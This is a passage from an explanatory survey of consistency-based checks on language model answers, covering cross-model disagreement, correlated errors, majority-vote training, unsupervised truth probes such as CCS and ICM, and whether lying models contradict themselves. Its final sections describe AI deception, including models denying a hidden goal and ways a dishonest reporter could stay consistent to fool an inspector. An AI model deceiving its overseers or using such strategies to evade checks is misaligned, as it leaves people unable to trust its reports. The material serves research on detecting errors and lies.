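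CRAG was the benchmark where asking GPT-5.1 "Are you sure?" worked better than asking sub-questions, and combining the two worked best. When the model's direct answer on CRAG was wrong, its decomposed answer matched it 60 percent of the time, so the disagreement check had a recall of only 0.40.

Madhwal and colleagues attribute the gain from combining the two checks to the different kinds of error they catch. A model can reach the same wrong answer by every route but express doubt when asked about it, or be sure of an answer that changes when the question is split up. Their rounded scores imply that asking the model caught roughly 60 percent of the errors on CRAG, and that the two checks together caught roughly 80 percent. If the checks missed errors independently, together they would catch 76 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.4), so they overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Combining them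 also produced false alarms on roughly 17 percent of right answers, compared with 6 percent for disagreement alone.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. They built a cross-model probe to use this difference. A second model processes the first model's answer, a new truth probe scores the answer from the second model's activations, and the final score is a weighted average of the two models' probe scores. On repeated errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones.

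Some of the improvement seems to come from using a stronger model, not just a different one. When Tan and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-7B's science answers with a model ten times larger from the same family, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's own probe. A Llama model similar in size to the larger Qwen also scored higher on its own than Qwen2.5-7B's probe (0.87 against 0.83). When the second model had only 3 billion parameters, the combined score rose by one to two points.

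Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid training a probe. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer once, and the method measures how improbable it finds the answer's tokens, using perplexity. In one example, Llama 3 8B says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the method flags the answer. (The right year is 1941.)

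On MMLU, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty about its tokens. The advantage was smaller on grade-school math (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75).

The method takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text. Comparing the two models' answers usually works better, but the second model then has to generate its own. The next table covers pairs in which the second model was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the first.

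| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with a text | Trivia without a text | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Comparing the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The 0.90 score on math is less impressive than it looks because the second model in several pairs was Qwen2.5-7B. It got 90 percent of these problems right, while the models it checked got as few as 24 percent, so its answers were almost an answer key. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral 7B on trivia, where the two were nearly equal in accuracy, the perplexity method scored 0.42, which is worse than chance. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the study doesn't show whether a peer can catch the errors of a leading model.

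### Different models often make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60 percent for 71 models on a four-option test, where choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33 percent. It was 42 percent for 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, where random choice would give 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

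These results are compatible with the 9.6 percent overlap that Tan and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, including some questions that the second, larger model got right. They also required the second model to repeat the error consistently. Suppose the second model is wrong on 30 percent of the questions and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. The overlap would then be 18 percent before testing for repetition.

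Ding found signs of the same pattern in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their general preferences among the options would have produced a match only 38 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance.

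In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of agreement between two models that adjusts for their accuracy. The score is (*c* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*), where *c* is the rate at which the models agree and *e* is the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree on about 81 percent by chance. If they agree on 95 percent, the score is 0.73. Goel and colleagues found that this score rises as models become more capable.

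Models used as judges also favoured answers from models like themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a larger panel helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

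Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, so a vote among them could be right on at most 94.8 percent. An estimate based only on how pairs of models fail together predicted 2.3 percent, so testing models two at a time underestimates how often they all fail. A disagreement check could still flag some of the 17 problems if the models gave different wrong answers. Some of these problems may also have mistakes in their answer keys.

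In separate tests, Chen found that the errors of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder benchmark. Patel and colleagues had assumed a correlation of 0.08 for their voting system. If the correlation were 0.38, their formula for correlated errors would give an error rate of about 2 percent for a panel of models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time.

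### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

Software engineers had already tried to make programs fail independently by having different people write them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities, working separately, write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every program on the same million test cases.

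Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. Programmers working separately can find the same part of a problem difficult and make equivalent mistakes there. Language models are less independent of each other than these students were, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

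### Accuracy matters more than variety

The usual advice is to choose a checker from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. They had 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, that happens at a rate of

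*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time if their errors are independent, and 9.8 percent of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this rate to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but making each model slightly more accurate, so that it accepts 15 percent of false claims, reduces the rate more, from 9.8 to 6.8 percent.

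When one kind of truth probe judged the claims, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so it would be better to measure a particular pair than to rely on which companies made the models.

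As with swapped comparisons, asking about the opposite claim can reveal some of these shared errors. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error, and we can tell this without an answer key. But if both accept only the false claim, each model's answers are consistent and the two models agree. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the unlabelled answers can distinguish this case from one where both models are right.

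### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also use agreement as a training signal. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct, and used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched it. The method requires no answer key, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

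Such gains are possible because the majority answer is often better than a single sample. Training makes the majority answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose every question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. On 70 percent of the questions, a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. On the other 30 percent, it gives the wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The table shows what happens if training makes the model always give its original majority answer.

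| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 70% |
| Two samples disagree | 48% | 0% |
| Error rate that this disagreement proves | 24% | 0% |
| Actual error rate | 46% | 30% |

The model is better overall than before, but it now answers so consistently that resampling can't find any of its remaining errors, and anyone who measured only consistency would think it made none. On questions where its majority answer was wrong, it used to be right 40 percent of the time and is now never right.

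Longer training can undo the gain in accuracy too. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding majority answers initially improved mathematical reasoning about as much as rewarding correct ones, but accuracy later collapsed suddenly. The model had learned to finish with the same answer whatever the problem, which earns the full reward because all the samples agree. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for several rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. Training helped only when the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy.

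Gorbett and colleagues found that training for consistency also hides errors in a simpler setting, the truth probes they used to judge claims. Probes trained on both a claim and its opposite rarely accepted both. Contradictions then exposed between 5 and 77 percent of the false claims that two probes shared in accepting, depending on the dataset and the kind of probe, compared with 20 to 98 percent for probes trained on only one claim from each pair. The probes trained on both claims still made shared errors, but in more of those errors they accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

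If a model is trained on majority votes over whole questions, breaking a question into parts might still expose its errors, because the reward never compared direct and decomposed answers. If developers also reward agreement between the two, they risk losing that check as well, because a model can earn the reward by correcting the wrong answer or by changing the right one to match it. A related problem arose without any training when ArbitrageForecaster's correction removed most contradictions between forecasts of opposite events but made the forecasts less accurate. Developers who want to rely on a disagreement check should therefore keep it out of the training reward and regularly measure how many errors it misses on new questions with known answers.

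## Searching for truth inside a model by consistency

The truth probes described so far learned from answers that people had marked right or wrong, so they depend on questions that people can answer. In 2022, researchers proposed training a probe on a model's internal activations without marked answers, using the rule that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. The negation check on forecasts uses the same rule to flag errors.

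A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may produce falsehoods that the raters can't spot. Researchers hoped that in both cases the model's activations might still contain information about the right answer.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called their method Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS. It has five steps:

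1. The experimenter writes each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a contrast pair, and exactly one of the two texts is true.
2. The model reads both texts, and the experimenter records its activations, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each.
3. The experimenter subtracts the average activations of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalisation, the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the last word.
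4. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to reduce two losses.
5. To answer a question, the experimenter averages the probability that "Yes" is true and one minus the probability that "No" is true. Above 0.5, the answer is yes.

If *p*⁺ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ its probability for the "No" text, the losses are

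consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The table shows why the method needs both.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the consistency loss, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything. With only the confidence loss, it could answer 0 to everything.

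The last two rows show that a probe has no loss whether it gives 1 to every true text or to every false text. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy under both labellings and reported the higher figure, which requires an answer key. They also described a way to identify the false group without a key. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. Whichever group the probe puts that combined claim in is the false group. This works only if the probe classifies combined claims correctly.

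### What it achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a film review was positive. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the test tasks. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for their tendency to favour one option. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

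In another test, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The result suggests that a probe can stay accurate when a model's answers get worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of false statements, because correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop. Most of the other models were unaffected. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were lying.

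They argued that CCS works because truth obeys the negation rule and few other features of a model's activations do. One of their results fits this explanation poorly. They also tried principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. This method uses neither of the two losses, but it was right 70.1 percent of the time, almost as often as CCS.

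### Any yes-or-no feature can have a perfect score

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved two theorems showing that the explanation also fails mathematically.

The first theorem concerns any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Suppose a probe sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The consistency loss is (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))², which is zero. The confidence loss is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is *h*. In the animal example, it would answer yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" because both mention an animal.

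The second theorem covers probes with nonzero loss. Wherever a trained probe's answer differs from an arbitrary list of answers, replacing *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻ reverses the probe's answer. The consistency loss stays the same because it is the square of *p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1, which only changes sign. The original confidence loss would change, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by using the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which the replacement doesn't change. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both losses are 0.01 before and after.

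So the losses alone can't distinguish truth from other features. But the theorems show only that the other probes exist as mathematical functions. The probe in CCS can only weight and add activations, so it may be unable to represent many features, and training may not find those it can represent. Which feature training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the random starting weights.

### Random words and a character's opinions

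Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained 50 probes for each test from different starting weights.

In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews perfectly.

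Another experiment added to the prompt the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing Alice's beliefs. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

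The third experiment avoided this ambiguity by leaving Alice's opinion of the new text out of the prompt. In the prompt's examples, Alice identified the topics of short texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. Principal component analysis stayed accurate here.

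Probes trained with the answer key worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers. But methods that didn't use the key often found something else.

### Does truth stand out anyway?

A defender of CCS can accept both theorems and reply that truth may still be the feature that training usually finds. Burns and colleagues had some evidence for this. Probes trained on one task often worked on unrelated ones, and a few contrast pairs were sometimes enough to train them, so the direction seemed easy to find. Farquhar and colleagues agree that the most prominent feature could be knowledge, but see no theoretical reason to expect it.

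Collin Burns has also argued that a model probably has only a few truth-like features, so a person could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs can obey the negation rule.

Some distractions are easier to remove. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) changed the normalisation step. They averaged the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel out whatever separates the true text from the false one. They then grouped pairs with similar averages and normalised each group separately.

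An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose that along one direction, the "Yes" activation exceeds the "No" activation by 3 for texts with "Banana" and by 1 for texts with "Shed". This difference grows by 0.5 when the correct answer is yes and shrinks by 0.5 when it is no.

| Added word | Correct answer | Difference | After subtracting the overall average (2) | After subtracting each group's average |
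|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | yes | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Banana | no | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | yes | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shed | no | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With the original normalisation, the sign of the result depends on the added word. With separate groups, it depends on the correct answer.

The next table shows the accuracy that Laurito and colleagues measured on film reviews with Mistral 7B.

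| Method | Random words, original | Random words, grouped | Alice's opinion, original | Alice's opinion, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Principal component analysis | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |

Probes trained with the correct answers reached 94 percent with random words and 85 percent with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found the distractions weaker overall than Farquhar and colleagues had found them, and they couldn't reproduce the result about companies on the three models they tried.

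Grouping doesn't separate what a model knows from what a character in the prompt would know. When a prompt presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith, the accuracy of CCS on a set of tricky claims rose from 66 to 76 percent with the original normalisation and from 65 to 76 percent with grouping. If CCS read only the model's own knowledge, the prompt should not have changed its accuracy.

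### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, combines consistency with a second requirement and doesn't use activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with many unmarked examples, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and search for the best way to label each one true or false. The score for a complete set of labels is

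*U* = *α* × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. To measure mutual predictability, the program shows the model all the examples and labels except one label, records the probability the model gives to the missing label, and repeats this for every example. It then adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. If the model can predict each of four labels with 90 percent probability from the other three, the total is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels have no pattern and the model gives each 50 percent, the total is −2.77.

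Predictability alone would favour labelling everything true, because identical labels are easy to predict. The logical rules prevent this. For example, two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step. It begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by *Δ*, it keeps the change with probability exp(−*Δ*/*T*), where *T* shrinks over time. Early on, this lets the search escape a poor set of labels. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

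ICM's results were much stronger than those of CCS. Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels did as well as models trained on the correct labels, both on math solutions and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. TruthfulQA matters more here because misconceptions are a rival set of answers that the model has read many times. For judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, ICM's labels were better training data than labels from individual human annotators. ICM was about 80 percent accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60 percent for people.

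Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

The researchers then designed a task on which ICM should fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because it finds concepts that the model already associates with the task, and the model did not associate good poems with the sun. Training on majority votes has a similar limit.

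### The stress tests of 2026

ICM's benchmarks may have been unusually favourable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that standard test sets rarely contain a feature more prominent than truth, usually have equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions with definite answers. They built new test sets without these advantages and ran several methods on Llama 3.1 models. The methods didn't include ICM, but did include a related one that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels as a guide. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

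To add a prominent feature unrelated to correctness, researchers gave the models one right and one wrong solution to a math problem and said that a professor had reached the answer in one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. Grouping activations before normalising them did not appreciably improve accuracy in the test with the professor.

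The prompt asked whether statements by politicians were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception was a group of methods that combined many probes based on principal components.

Unbalanced data should be a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is false, all the "Yes" texts are false and all the "No" texts are true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false as well. But CCS worked as well or better when all the math solutions in the training set were wrong, and considerably worse when all were right. The researchers don't explain why.

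A more realistic test involved detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method without labeled answers achieved an AUROC above 0.75 in ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. A probe trained on an unrelated task, using labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

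To test methods on questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun rights. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle. They measured what share of the variation in all scores came from the math solutions. That share would approach 100 percent if the opinions all scored near the middle, and would be 50 percent if the two kinds of text had the same distribution of scores. No method without labeled answers for the task reached 60 percent, even though some ranked the math solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

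They also tried combining up to 256 probes, in the hope that at least some tracked truth, and training a probe with both the CCS losses and labelled answers to easy questions. Both remedies sometimes helped, as combining probes did with the politicians' statements, but neither worked reliably.

The method could be even harder to use in practice, because the researchers used the answer key to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". Someone without a key would have to decide another way, and might never notice that the method had failed.

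### What the theory of coherence proves

Wen and colleagues showed that labels chosen for their coherence can be accurate, but not why. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a given model assigns to the whole set:

*χ* = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ given *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ given *a*₁ and *a*₂) + …

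This differs slightly from ICM's measure, which predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones. Without its minus sign, *χ* is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the answers using the model's probabilities, so coherent sets are those with short descriptions.

In one of their examples, a model gives a 30 percent chance that a person puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It gives 17.5 percent to each of four other combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.51 for each of the others, even though mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35 against 30 percent) and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries.

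Even here, coherent answers can be less accurate. If the model's probabilities are correct, answering "mayonnaise" twice gets 30 percent of individual answers right on average, while answering "mustard" and "ketchup" gets 35 percent. The coherent pair is still more likely to have both answers right.

Qiu and colleagues prove two main results. The first assumes that someone has the correct answers to *N* questions, drawn at random from the full set. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the accuracy of any set of answers on those *N* questions differs from its accuracy on all of them by at most

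√((−2*χ* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*)

With 10,000 known answers and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is about 10 percentage points for a coherence of −100 and 32 points for a coherence of −1,000. The bound also holds for a coherent conspiracy theory. Its accuracy on the known questions will be low, which by the bound means its overall accuracy is low too. Coherence makes the test on known questions more informative, but rejecting the theory still requires the known answers.

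The second result is that, among methods that favour short descriptions, the best guaranteed accuracy comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues take a pretrained language model to be the best available approximation of that process. The guarantee covers only the worst cases, so a method with a better guarantee can still do worse on typical problems. Qiu and colleagues haven't directly compared using a pretrained model with the alternatives.

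Both results also assume that the order in which the model considers the answers doesn't affect their joint probability, which is only approximately true for language models. Neither result covers a search that uses coherence alone, with no known answers, as ICM does. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that such a search can work equally well under certain conditions.

Their experiments are small. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly answered 100 math problems using its own earlier answers as examples, and its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent. On problems outside that set, accuracy rose from about 30 to 40 percent. In early trials, the process sometimes settled on answers that were coherent but poor, so the researchers drew some answers from the original prompt to keep it stable.

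They also respond to the objection that a search for coherence could end in a conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of text, so a theory that contradicts most of it will have low probability and therefore low coherence. They leave open whether this is enough to pick out a single best set of beliefs. The reply is most convincing on subjects where the training text is mostly right, and less so for widespread misconceptions and questions nobody has answered, which are the cases CCS was meant to handle.

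### Choosing among consistent sets of beliefs

For 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, 2²⁰ (about a million) sets of answers satisfy the negation rule by giving each question and its negation opposite answers, and only one set is entirely right. When questions are related, rules that connect them exclude many sets of answers, but they can't exclude the beliefs of a person who is consistent and mistaken.

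Consistency checks on answers have the same limit. For example, the program that multiplies by 7 instead of 6 still passes the addition test. To conclude that consistent answers are true, a user needs other evidence that favours the true set of beliefs, such as a sample of known answers or knowledge that the model was trained on reliable text.

The known answers have to cover the same subject as the questions being tested. In the experiment about companies, Farquhar and colleagues used only texts on other topics to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". A probe that matched Alice's opinions did well on those texts but gave wrong answers about companies. A few known answers about companies would have exposed the problem, while even ten about films and animals would not.

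## Whether a model that lies would contradict itself

A wrong answer can be an error, where the model has no correct belief to report, or a lie, where it asserts something it represents as false. The checks described so far look for both. Some researchers hope that contradictions can also expose lies in particular, because a false story is harder to keep consistent than the truth.

To call an answer a lie, researchers need a practical test of what the model believes. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. GPT-3.5, for example, named New York City as the capital of France when the prompt told it to lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

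- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
- The model makes the statement once the experimenter removes a pressure to deny it.
- The model could have done well in training only by learning that the statement is true.

By this standard, a statement that happens to be true is still a lie if the model believes it is false. A check for wrong answers would not detect such a lie.

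Training a model to say something false doesn't necessarily produce a liar. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

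### Why a flag can't separate errors from lies

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the question of which company developed the first commercial microprocessor (Intel). The experimenter asks it three times on its own and three times after the remark "I've always been a loyal AMD user".

| Type of model | Answers to the plain question | Answers after the remark |
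|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Intel, Intel, Intel | Intel, Intel, Intel |
| Mistaken | AMD, AMD, AMD | AMD, AMD, AMD |
| Guessing | Fairchild, Intel, IBM | AMD, Qualcomm, Nvidia |
| Deceptive | Intel, Intel, Intel | AMD, AMD, AMD |

A disagreement check that takes one answer from each column can get "Intel" and "AMD" from either the guessing model or the deceptive one. Repeating both versions separates those two models, but even a consistent switch between answers doesn't prove a lie. The remark may have changed which answer the model found most likely, as users' wrong suggestions seem to have done in the experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. A model that lied the same way every time would look just like the mistaken one.

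Sometimes reading a model's answers can't show whether it is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie from that model and honest from the other. A truth probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, but only because it read the models' activations.

### The argument from the cost of lying

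Suppose a model reviews a building plan and falsely reports that the building has enough fire exits. In separate conversations, an inspector asks how many people the building holds, how many exits the plan shows, and how many exits the rules require for that number of people. A truthful model can answer all three questions from the plan and the rules, but a lying model has to falsify at least one answer to stay consistent with its report, without seeing the original question or its earlier replies. If it answers all three truthfully, the answers together will contradict its report.

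A model will find it harder to keep a lie consistent over more questions. If it has a 90 percent chance of recognising that a question bears on its lie, and each failure produces a contradiction, it will avoid contradicting itself 59 percent of the time over five independent questions and 12 percent of the time over twenty.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed a version of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening. People train the reporter on situations they can judge for themselves and hope it will also answer honestly when a thief has tampered with the cameras in a way nobody can see.

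In training, a "direct translator", which reports what the predictor has worked out, would do as well as a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter for inconsistencies between situations. For example, if a thief tampers with the cameras in two nearly identical situations but leaves visible traces in only one, the human simulator will report tampering only there. If the trainers pick the situations to compare at random, a dishonest reporter has no way to determine in advance which other answers it has to match, so answering honestly might take the least computation.

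Christiano and colleagues raise the objection that a dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent on every check people can apply. They suspect this is always possible, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. The effort needed to satisfy people depends mainly on how people understand the world. If the predictor is far more complicated than that understanding, faking consistency could take less work than translating what the predictor knows. But they call this objection "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still favour honesty.

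There is little direct evidence that lying takes a language model extra effort. *Rift* (2026), a study of models' activations, let models invent their own lies in a bluffing game. It reports that a measure of the activations' complexity was higher for every invented lie than for the matching true answer, and higher still when the prompt told the model to hide the lie. However, that prompt was longer, and the measure can rise with length. Even a real increase in effort wouldn't show that the model was more likely to contradict itself.

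### How a liar could stay consistent

The human simulator can easily pass a disagreement check. Suppose a thief has stolen the diamond and made the camera show a picture of it. We ask whether the diamond was in the vault this morning, whether anyone has removed it since, and whether it is there now. The human simulator answers yes, no and yes. These answers are consistent because they all describe the world as a well-informed but deceived person would see it. Language models learn a great deal about what people believe, so they have the knowledge needed to give such answers.

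A model could also invent a false world of its own. In a follow-up to the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that picks one possible world compatible with what people can observe and answers as if that world were real. In the fire-exit example, the model could follow the rule "answer as if the plan showed one more exit". It would not need to remember earlier conversations, because it could apply the same rule in each one and work out the rest with its ordinary reasoning. The inspector could still catch it by counting the exits on the plan, but that would be checking the answer against a known fact rather than testing its consistency with other answers.

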